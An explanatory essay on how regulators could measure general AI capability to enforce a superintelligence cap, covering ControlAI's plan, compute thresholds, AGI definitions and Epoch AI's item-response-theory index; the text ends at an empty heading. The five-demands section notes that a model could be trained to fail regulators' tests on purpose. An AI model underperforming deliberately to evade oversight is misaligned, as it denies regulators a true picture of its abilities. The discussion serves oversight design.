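# Measuring AI capability well enough to enforce a cap on general AI

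## What a cap on general AI asks regulators to measure

A capability cap forbids anyone to build or use an AI system above a stated level of ability. The caps under discussion concern general capability, meaning ability across many kinds of cognitive task rather than at one task such as chess. Supporters of a cap fear superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at almost everything and that nobody yet knows how to control. They want governments to ban it outright instead of trusting its makers to manage it. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed, but no regulator has an accepted way to measure general capability. Anyone who drafts a cap must therefore also work out how officials would tell whether a system exceeds it.

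By late 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI had reached legislatures in the US and the UK (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked their government to back a ban put forward by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, drew an objection about measurement. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the sponsors either meant to outlaw products now on sale or defined the ban too loosely to tell whether it covers them.

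### The plan and its three phases

Few proposals for a halt are detailed enough for anyone to check whether they could work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) counted *A Narrow Path* among those few in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published the plan in October 2024, with its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, as lead author.

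*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Kasten and Bilge, 2024) proposes three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions strong enough to "prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Phase 1, "Stability", would add international bodies so that neither rogue developers nor rivalry between states causes the Phase 0 rules to collapse. One body would carry out inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Another would run a joint laboratory and share its proven-safe results with member countries. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would build "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and use it to design powerful AI that people can control.

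The 20-year figure was chosen partly to make planners check whether all the measures together would hold that long, as Andrea Miotti explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode from October 2024. It also reflects a guess at how slowly governments build institutions and how slowly a new science develops.

Under Phase 0 of the plan, developers may not build AIs that improve other AIs or that can break out of their computing environment, and they may deploy a system only with a valid safety justification. The condition that matters most for measurement is the "licensing regime and restrictions on the general intelligence of AI systems", which *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (Wood, 2024) lists among the plan's headings.

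### How licences would enforce the cap

In March 2025, ControlAI proposed numerical thresholds for the licensing regime in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a reply to the White House science office's request for advice on AI policy. A new regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on two numbers), counted over the whole training run. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a trigger. A data centre would need a compute licence if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Anyone who builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which also covers later modifications that make the model more capable.

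A data centre exactly at the licensing threshold, running at full capacity, would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. Miotti describes the same reasoning for limits on the size of data centres, using the nuclear arms control term "breakout time" for the time a cheater would need to reach the prohibited amount. Inspectors could notice the violation during that time.

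A developer who crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must submit a plan for managing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down, and may then proceed. The cap on ability is a separate prohibition in the same document: "AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks." A shorter brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, lists the penalties for a breach. The regulator could withdraw the developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it in the criminal courts.

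A company facing penalties like these would want to know exactly where the line is, but the documents are vague about it. Both refer to "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside the compute thresholds, but neither names a test or gives a score. An AI Safety Board of experts would set the thresholds later. ControlAI and Miotti also describe the dangerous level variously as matching people at every economically valuable task, being smarter than any human, and being smarter than most humans combined. A system could pass the lowest of these levels weeks or years before the highest, and nobody has the measurements to tell which.

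Miotti offered one concrete test on the podcast. Under the licensing regime, testers would give an AI system the work that remote workers do, meaning people who do their jobs entirely through a computer. If the system did better than the workers, the regulator would treat it as having crossed a compute threshold, even if its developer had used little computing power. The test is meant to catch an algorithmic breakthrough that makes a small model unexpectedly capable.

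### How developers make a model, and how they test it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the model performs well. Developers do this in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model an enormous body of text and have it predict each next fragment of a word. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. Developers can measure it during the run, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic considered it in late 2026 as a possible yardstick for the whole industry.

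Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward from a human judge or an automatic checker. They also connect the model to tools such as a web browser and let it work through a problem at length before it answers. These steps can greatly improve a model while adding little to the computing power already spent on pretraining. In 2024, Miotti gave the example of OpenAI's o1, then new, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering. Someone can therefore make a model much better after a regulator has tested it, and ControlAI's application licence is an attempt to address this problem.

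Three more terms recur in arguments about caps. An evaluation is any test of what a system can do, from a quiz to weeks of probing by specialists. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. MMLU, for instance, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many school and university subjects. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is really about. Computing power is the leading proxy for ability, and limits on it are also central to *Taking control* (2023) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

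### The missing yardstick

In the introduction to their plan, Miotti and colleagues write that no one can predict how intelligent advanced AIs will be before developers build them, and that there are only "incredibly limited methods to accurately measure their competence after development". These are separate gaps, because a good test of finished systems would still not predict how intelligent the next one will be.

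The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked Miotti why scaling laws are not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. These are fitted formulas that link a model's size, training data and computing power to its pretraining loss. Miotti answered that they are observed regularities, without an underlying theory like those in physics. A developer who uses ten times the computing power can expect a stronger model, but cannot say in advance that it will write code at a given human level or become able to persuade people. The formulas have also changed. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that correcting the balance brought large gains from the same computing power. Miotti still called compute the best proxy available, but warned that regulators cannot always rely on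 it.

The plan's rule against "unbounded" AIs also requires prediction, because a developer must be able to show before deployment which dangerous things a system cannot do. This is feasible for narrow systems. If a network has seen only medical scans and can output only a diagnosis, its maker can be confident that it will not break into computers. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has similarly clear limits. A general model does not, and Miotti observed that people may still be discovering new abilities in one a year after its testing. Miotti thinks better methods could bound general systems in principle, but said nobody had done it.

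Miotti compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature. People could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another long before anyone had a thermometer. From such crude comparisons they developed scales, and eventually a quantity they could use for prediction. In Miotti's view, judgements about AI are still at the stage of crude comparison: most people would say a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but nobody can say whether a given model is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person.

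Miotti argued that benchmarks have not filled the gap because machine-learning researchers have treated them as targets. They publish a simple test, developers optimise for it and sometimes train on its contents, scores reach the maximum, and the field moves on to another test. Scores on MMLU were already close to the maximum in 2024. Miotti argued that a harder exam does not solve this, since it mostly ranks AI systems against one another, while a policymaker needs to know how they compare with people, such as whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. To measure that, Miotti wants governments and economists to develop "grounded" benchmarks, in which people and AI systems do the same real work.

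With a mature science of intelligence, the cap would be simple to describe. Researchers would find the level at which AI could overpower people, apply a safety factor as engineers do for bridges, and forbid anything above the reduced level. Docker doubted that history works this way, since people built steam engines before they had the theory. Miotti agreed that a product can precede its theory, and said that AI already has. But Miotti replied that engineers can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash and try again, whereas a mistake with superintelligence might allow no second attempt. Miotti's own evidence from nuclear weapons is mixed. The makers of the first atomic bomb had a theory that let them calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, yet some later weapons far exceeded their designers' predictions. Even with a good science of intelligence, the cap would have to allow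 for errors.

The plan's sequence is awkward because the cap belongs to Phase 0, to be adopted immediately, while the science needed to measure it belongs to Phase 2. The plan presents superintelligence as a threat of extinction within perhaps three to fifteen years of 2024, and the 20-year prohibition is meant to provide time for the science, which is expected to take a long time. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), from September 2026, still urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". But regulators would need some way to measure capability from the first day of a prohibition, and until the science arrives they would have only computing power, the remote-worker comparison and whatever benchmarks exist.

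Wood, a British futurist who supports the plan, thought this was the part to change and argued for urgent work on the measurement science from the start. Wood would also make the rules depend on how that science goes. Countries would first ban specific steps towards superintelligence. If the science went badly, they would tighten the ban into a pause on all new AI platforms, and if it went well, they might let a single international body proceed. Miotti's position on the podcast was closer to Wood's than the layout of the phases suggests, since Miotti wanted governments to start formalising benchmarks at once and accept that the first attempts would be poor.

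Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of the technical measures that a halt would need. They rated defining compute thresholds "High", meaning that no technological hurdle remains, and defining capability thresholds "Medium", meaning that real-world use needs significant effort. They call the grades preliminary. "Medium" is probably too high for a cap on general ability, because their example of a capability threshold is a specific ability, that of a system to copy itself and keep running without human help. Testers can at least try to test for that directly, but no comparable single act shows that a system is generally too capable.

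A regulator could make up for an inaccurate measure of capability by setting the cap very low. That would also restrict harmless and useful systems, which is Schlangen's complaint about the Sanders bill, and would make it harder to keep most of the benefits of AI short of superintelligence, as ControlAI wants to do. The closer a government lets developers come to the dangerous level, the more accurate the measurement has to be.

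### Five demands on a measure

An enforceable cap asks five things of whatever measure it uses.

1. The measure has to track the ability that matters. A system might beat every human on a multiple-choice exam and still fail at a month of ordinary office work, so a cap written in exam marks would stop the wrong systems. The remote-worker comparison does better on this point than any quiz, and better than computing power, which says nothing about what a developer got for the money.

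2. It has to put different developers' systems on one scale. If one company reports its model's first answers while a rival lets its model browse the web and keeps the best of fifty tries, their scores do not show whose system is closer to the cap. FLOP is the same unit everywhere, which is much of its appeal, though a developer with better methods gets more ability from each one.

3. It has to give warning before training ends. A developer who first learns from tests of the finished model that it exceeds the cap has already built the thing the law forbids, and someone may steal it. Developers choose their computing budget before they start, so a compute limit passes easily. The remote-worker comparison fails, because testers need a working system before they can give it any work.

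4. Its error has to be known. If the cap is 100 on some scale and a model scores 95, the regulator must know whether the true figure could be 97 or 130. OpenAI has already met a version of this problem with its own safety rules. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, describe its announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. "Cannot rule out" places a system neither above a line nor below it, and a law would have to provide for that answer.

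5. It has to survive attempts to game it. A developer who wants a licence could train a model to fail the regulator's questions while leaving its skill intact everywhere else. The gaming that Miotti describes in today's benchmarks runs the other way, since companies want high scores to advertise. Under a cap they would want low ones, and a test's good record against inflated scores is no evidence that it can detect a deliberately poor performance.

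## What "general capability" could mean as a quantity

Measuring general capability requires first defining it. Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence in machines. Under one, an inspector would have to compute an infinite sum. Under another, the inspector would give the system the kind of tests that psychologists give people, and under a third, compare it with skilled workers. The choice of definition affects which systems would exceed a cap.

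### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything a system can act in and get rewards from, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. Their formula adds up a system's performance across all of them:

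Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

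Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they want to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, intelligence tests count 10 as the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. Their definition of intelligence also separates general ability from narrow skill. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small share of the total, and Deep Blue is useless in the others.

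Inspectors cannot calculate the score because it depends on K, which no algorithm can compute in general. To prove that a program is the shortest, one must rule out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. A search can therefore find shorter programs without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only a theoretical definition" that is unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly.

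An approximation would still depend on a choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formula assumes a particular "reference machine", which amounts to choosing a language. Legg and Hutter argued that this choice hardly matters, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a fixed number of bits can be enough to overturn the ranking. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, the paper constructs a reference machine on which that behaviour scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The machine gives a very large weight to an environment that gives no further reward to any system once it departs from the chosen behaviour.

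A law that adopted the formula would thus have to name a reference machine, and developers could reasonably dispute the choice. Another problem, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, is that nearly the whole score comes from environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. People who fear superintelligence worry about what a system could do in the real world, a very complicated environment that would barely affect the score.

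### A version that testers can run

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a test derived from the same mathematics that testers can give to a model in practice. It replaces K with a quantity introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A longer running time increases this sum, so a search can abandon slow programs, and the quantity becomes computable.

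The reference machine is a small language model that anyone can download, and its programs are instructions in plain English. The more probable the words of an instruction are under the model, the fewer bits it takes to encode. In each test item, the test-taker sees the start of a sequence, such as the initials of the chemical elements in order, and must give the next five terms. The item's difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest instruction that gets the reference machine from the visible terms to the continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of word fragments the machine processes. Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the search needed to find the answer.

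The procedure generated 151 items, of which 51 passed every check with the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Twelve other models then took the test, and each model's ability was the difficulty at which it would solve half the items. Fewer models solved the harder items, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. The ability scores correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score that covers ten of the twelve models. Even the strongest of the twelve, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a predicted success rate below one in three on some items. This is useful for a cap because a weak examiner can set certified questions that a much stronger system fails.

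But the reference machine still affects the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved at least two-thirds of items up to a difficulty of 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 59. With Phi-4, which also certified a different set of items, Haiku reached 59 bits and Flash-Lite 71. The test also consists entirely of sequences, so an inspector would learn how well a system finds patterns but would have to make assumptions about its other abilities. Hernández-Orallo proposes games and other interactive problems as a next step.

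### Comparing machines with people

Other definitions measure AI against human performance. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper separately rates whether a system does this on one task or on a wide range of them. It doesn't fix a list of tasks, so an inspector would have to choose them, recruit skilled people for each and compare results, much as Miotti's remote-worker test would require. The scale also can't distinguish a system slightly better than the best human from one vastly better, because both beat everyone,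 and this is the range that most worries supporters of a cap.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Most modern IQ tests are based on the theory. The paper adapts the theory's tests to machines, sorts them into ten domains and gives each domain 10 points, so that 100 points would mean AGI. It reports these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

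| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An inspector could follow this recipe, but it is less exact than it looks in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to make their own estimates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, credits this definition with a structure that its proponents cannot quietly revise, because psychologists fixed the list of abilities long ago. It finds that much else is discretionary,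 including how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight and combine the domains.

The definition also leaves out workarounds for a weakness. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but developers often make up for this by putting whole document collections into the text a model works from. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. But if a system with no long-term memory can still do a month of somebody's job using notes and a search tool, a regulator ought to count that ability toward the cap.

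In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would assess AI systems on autonomy, generality and capability together. He considers systems with only one of these features the least troublesome, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable). He thinks systems with two of the features need serious precautions, and systems with all three should stay forbidden.

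This describes the danger better than a test of mental ability alone, because a brilliant system that only answers questions poses different risks from one that pursues its own projects. But an inspector would have to measure three features instead of one, and someone would have to set a limit for each. The chapter gives no scale for any of them. Autonomy is especially hard to measure in a finished model, since a customer can turn a passive model into an active one by adding a simple program that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions.

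### How the choice of weights changes the answer

Current systems have very uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged". Suppose that model A scores 90 on programming and 40 on long-term planning, while model B scores 60 on both. If the two skills count equally, A averages 65 and B averages 60, so A ranks as more capable. If planning counts for 70% of the total, A drops to 55 and B stays at 60. A ranks higher only if programming counts for more than 40%. Under a cap of 62, model A would be illegal with equal weights but legal with planning at 70%, even though its abilities are the same.

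Weights matter much less when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A regulator can usually rank a model against a predecessor several years older with some confidence. Ranking rival models of the same generation is much harder, and those are the models likely to be near the cap at the same time.

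A plain average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build the objection into the number itself. Fourati calculates a whole family of averages, from the ordinary one to much stricter ones in which a single weak domain pulls the total down, and then takes the mean of the family. By this method GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

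The stricter method also requires an arbitrary choice. Some of its averages fall to zero if any domain scores zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶. With that floor, the geometric mean, one of these averages, gives GPT-5 16%. With a floor of 1%, it would give about 39%. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much ability a zero in memory storage represents, and the tests cannot measure that.

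The right average for a cap depends on the cap's purpose. A strict average suits a cap meant to detect when AI has become a full substitute for a person, because a person with no memory cannot hold a job. It may be a poor choice for stopping dangerous systems, since a system could be dangerous because it is superhuman in a few domains and still get a low score because it is bad at music.

### Does one number exist?

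All these schemes impose a total on separate abilities. A total derived from the data would be more convincing. Human test scores partly provide one, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor. They use factor analysis, which estimates a small number of hidden scores that would reproduce the differences between individuals on many tests.

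Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56. But three factors fitted the data better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next fragment of text) and reasoning. These factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation respectively, and 82% together (figures are rounded).

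These figures do not show how much a single number would capture, because the analysis spreads the shared variation across all three factors. The average correlation gives a rough answer. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the best single weighted score must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) ÷ 27, or about 58%, of the variation between those models. It might have missed up to about 42%.

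Of the three factors, reasoning correlated positively with training models to follow instructions (0.44), while language modelling correlated negatively (−0.50). This was an early sign that post-training can make a model more useful but worse at predicting text, which matters for any plan to measure capability by prediction error.

The study has clear weaknesses. Its score on a standard measure of fit was 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.9, and Burnell and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small sample. Seventeen of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes of the same design, so the sample held fewer than 29 independent cases. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

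Even where a dominant factor appears, it may not be intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, analyses a larger set of results from a public leaderboard of open models and argues that the dominant factor in such data is mostly a stand-in for model size. Language models, unlike human brains, vary in size by a factor of a thousand, and bigger ones do better at nearly everything. Kearns therefore built a statistical model that accounts for size separately. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. The abilities that remained predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than scaling-law methods did.

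If Kearns is right, a cap on the general factor would partly be a cap on model size, which regulators can already limit by restricting computing power. The main reason to measure ability directly is to catch small models that are unusually capable, and a factor that mostly reflects size would do that poorly.

Factor analysis has a more basic limitation for setting a cap. A factor describes differences among the models in the sample, so a task that every model fails adds nothing to it. If no system yet has the dangerous abilities, the general factor of today's models doesn't include them, and the relation between that factor and the danger is a guess. The correlations behind the factor could also weaken, for instance if companies specialised their models more.

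On balance, a single number can summarise much of how today's models differ. That is enough for Epoch AI to build an index on, but it does not show that the number measures what a cap is meant to limit.

### Ranking without distance

Even if regulators agreed on a test and its weights, they would still have to decide what the scores mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners finished. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as that between 20 and 30. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which makes it meaningful to say that one thing is twice as long as another.

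A benchmark score of 80% means twice as many correct answers as a score of 40%, but nobody has shown that equal steps in correct answers are equal steps in ability. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same test. Measured in points, progress slowed sharply, from a gain of 40 to a gain of 9. Measured in errors, it sped up, because the first improvement cut mistakes fivefold and the second cut them tenfold. Statisticians often convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and on that scale the two improvements are about 2.2 and 2.4, nearly equal. All three methods put the models in the same order, and the test results cannot establish which method measures the distances between them correctly.

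The same problem arises in mental testing, where the psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that testers assume their scores have equal units without checking that the ability itself does. More elaborate statistical methods don't remove the problem, because the distances they assign between models depend partly on the curve the statistician assumes between ability and test score.

It also undermines comparisons between tests. Fourati considers 24% a more realistic score for GPT-5 than 58%, partly because it is closer to the roughly 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark. But a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. The benchmark's designers could have halved or doubled those scores by choosing harder or easier puzzles.

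Hernández-Orallo claims to have a ratio scale, and the claim has some support because a bit has a meaning outside the test. A model whose ability is ten bits higher can solve problems that need about a thousand times as much search. But the scale measures the difficulty of continuing sequences, so a regulator can't use it to tell how much better the model has become at office work or at breaking into computers. The number of bits also depends on the reference machine.

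An ordinal scale is enough for a cap, because regulators need to know only whether a system is above or below the line. Rescaling the scores and the line in a way that preserves order doesn't change which systems are above the line. Regulators could choose an existing model whose risks they accept and ban anything that ranks above it on an agreed set of tests, without measuring how far above it is. The tests would need questions hard enough to separate systems near the line, and the weight given to each test would have to stay fixed, because changing the weights can reverse the order.

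A forecast of when a company will reach a cap depends on how distances between scores are measured. Suppose that a company's models scored 70%, 80% and 90% in three successive years and the cap is at 95%. If the score keeps rising by 10 points a year, the company will reach the cap in six months. If the log-odds of the score keep rising at the latest year's rate, it will take about eleven months. A regulator deciding whether to license the next training run would have no evidence in the scores for preferring either forecast. A safety margin raises the same difficulty, because a requirement to stop ten points short of the cap demands more caution on some parts of the scale than on others.

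## Combining many tests into one score

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best models then get nearly every question right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A cap meant to last 20 years would outlast many such tests, so a regulator would need a way to compare a model that took the old tests with one that took only the new ones. School examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because pupils in different years sit different papers. They solved it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty at the same time.

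### How item response theory works

The theory gives each model one number, an ability C. It gives each test two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic formula, which draws an S-shaped curve, turns them into the score that the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as ability falls below it. The log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), so anyone who knows a test's difficulty D and slope α can convert a score into an ability C.

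A test's slope sets how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
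| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at ranking two models that are both near 145, but WeirdML still gives useful information about much weaker or stronger models.

Suppose a regulator wants to compare model A, which scored 73% on an easy test, with model B, which scored 38% on a hard one. Neither model took the other's test, so the regulator can't compare their raw scores without knowing how much harder the hard test is. An older model, M, took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both tests have a slope of 0.1.

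1. The log-odds of 88% are about 2. Dividing by the slope gives 20, so M's ability is 20 points above the difficulty of the easy test.
2. The log-odds of 50% are 0, so M's ability equals the difficulty of the hard test. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder. Put the easy test at 100 and the hard test at 120.
3. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so A is 10 points above the easy test, at 110.
4. The log-odds of 38% are about −0.5, so B is 5 points below the hard test, at 115.

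B is the more able model, although its score was about half of A's. The formula also estimates the missing results, about 27% for A on the hard test and about 82% for B on the easy one.

The whole comparison depends on M. If M had scored 95% on the easy test because its training text contained some of the questions, the hard test would seem 29 points harder instead of 20, and B's lead over A would grow from 5 points to more than 14, even though neither A nor B had changed. Real applications use many linking models, both to reduce the effect of any single bad result and to estimate the slopes, which were given in the example.

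The 100 in step 2 was arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change them either, so whoever fits the formula has to choose a starting point and a unit.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Examiners usually fit the formula to single questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a benchmark, because more detailed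 results aren't available for many benchmarks.

A single ability number per model predicted benchmark results fairly well. On average, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. The errors tended to be similar for models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

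The Epoch Capabilities Index is the continuously updated version of this work. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range carry little information. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

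Three mathematics tests show how tests of different difficulty overlap. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong American pupils, and FrontierMath contains problems that challenge professional mathematicians. In the data Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index, GPT-4 from 2023 got 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock contest. GPT-5, at a medium effort setting, got 87% on the mock contest and 25% on FrontierMath. None of these tests alone could measure the distance between the two models well, but the three together can when scores from the models in between are included.

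### Error bars, the record and the trend

Epoch AI has estimated the uncertainty in two ways. For the scores it drew from the index in September 2026, it used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the observed results, fitting the formula again and recording each model's new score. The middle 90% of those scores form the interval. The current method is Bayesian and starts from very wide assumptions about every ability and difficulty, then computes which combinations are plausible given the data. Each model's score is the average of its plausible abilities, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks affect the scores less.

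Epoch AI's September table includes these scores:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

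The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI assigned their scores. The other intervals describe a model's position relative to the anchors and widen with distance from them. GPT-5.1, which is next to an anchor, has an interval about 2 points wide. Claude Fable 5 scores 12 points higher, and its interval is more than 6 points wide. The intervals of the three strongest models in the table overlap almost completely, so the index does not show which of them was ahead. The intervals are also calculated as if the formula were right, so they do not account for the possibility that one number is the wrong way to describe a model.

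The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. With earlier kinds of model it rose by 6 points a year, and this change of pace matters for forecasting. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was at the top of the range forecast by Epoch AI's September trend line, which had put the best model of early November at about 168 and the next record-setter at roughly 164 to 174 (90% range).

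### Anthropic's version

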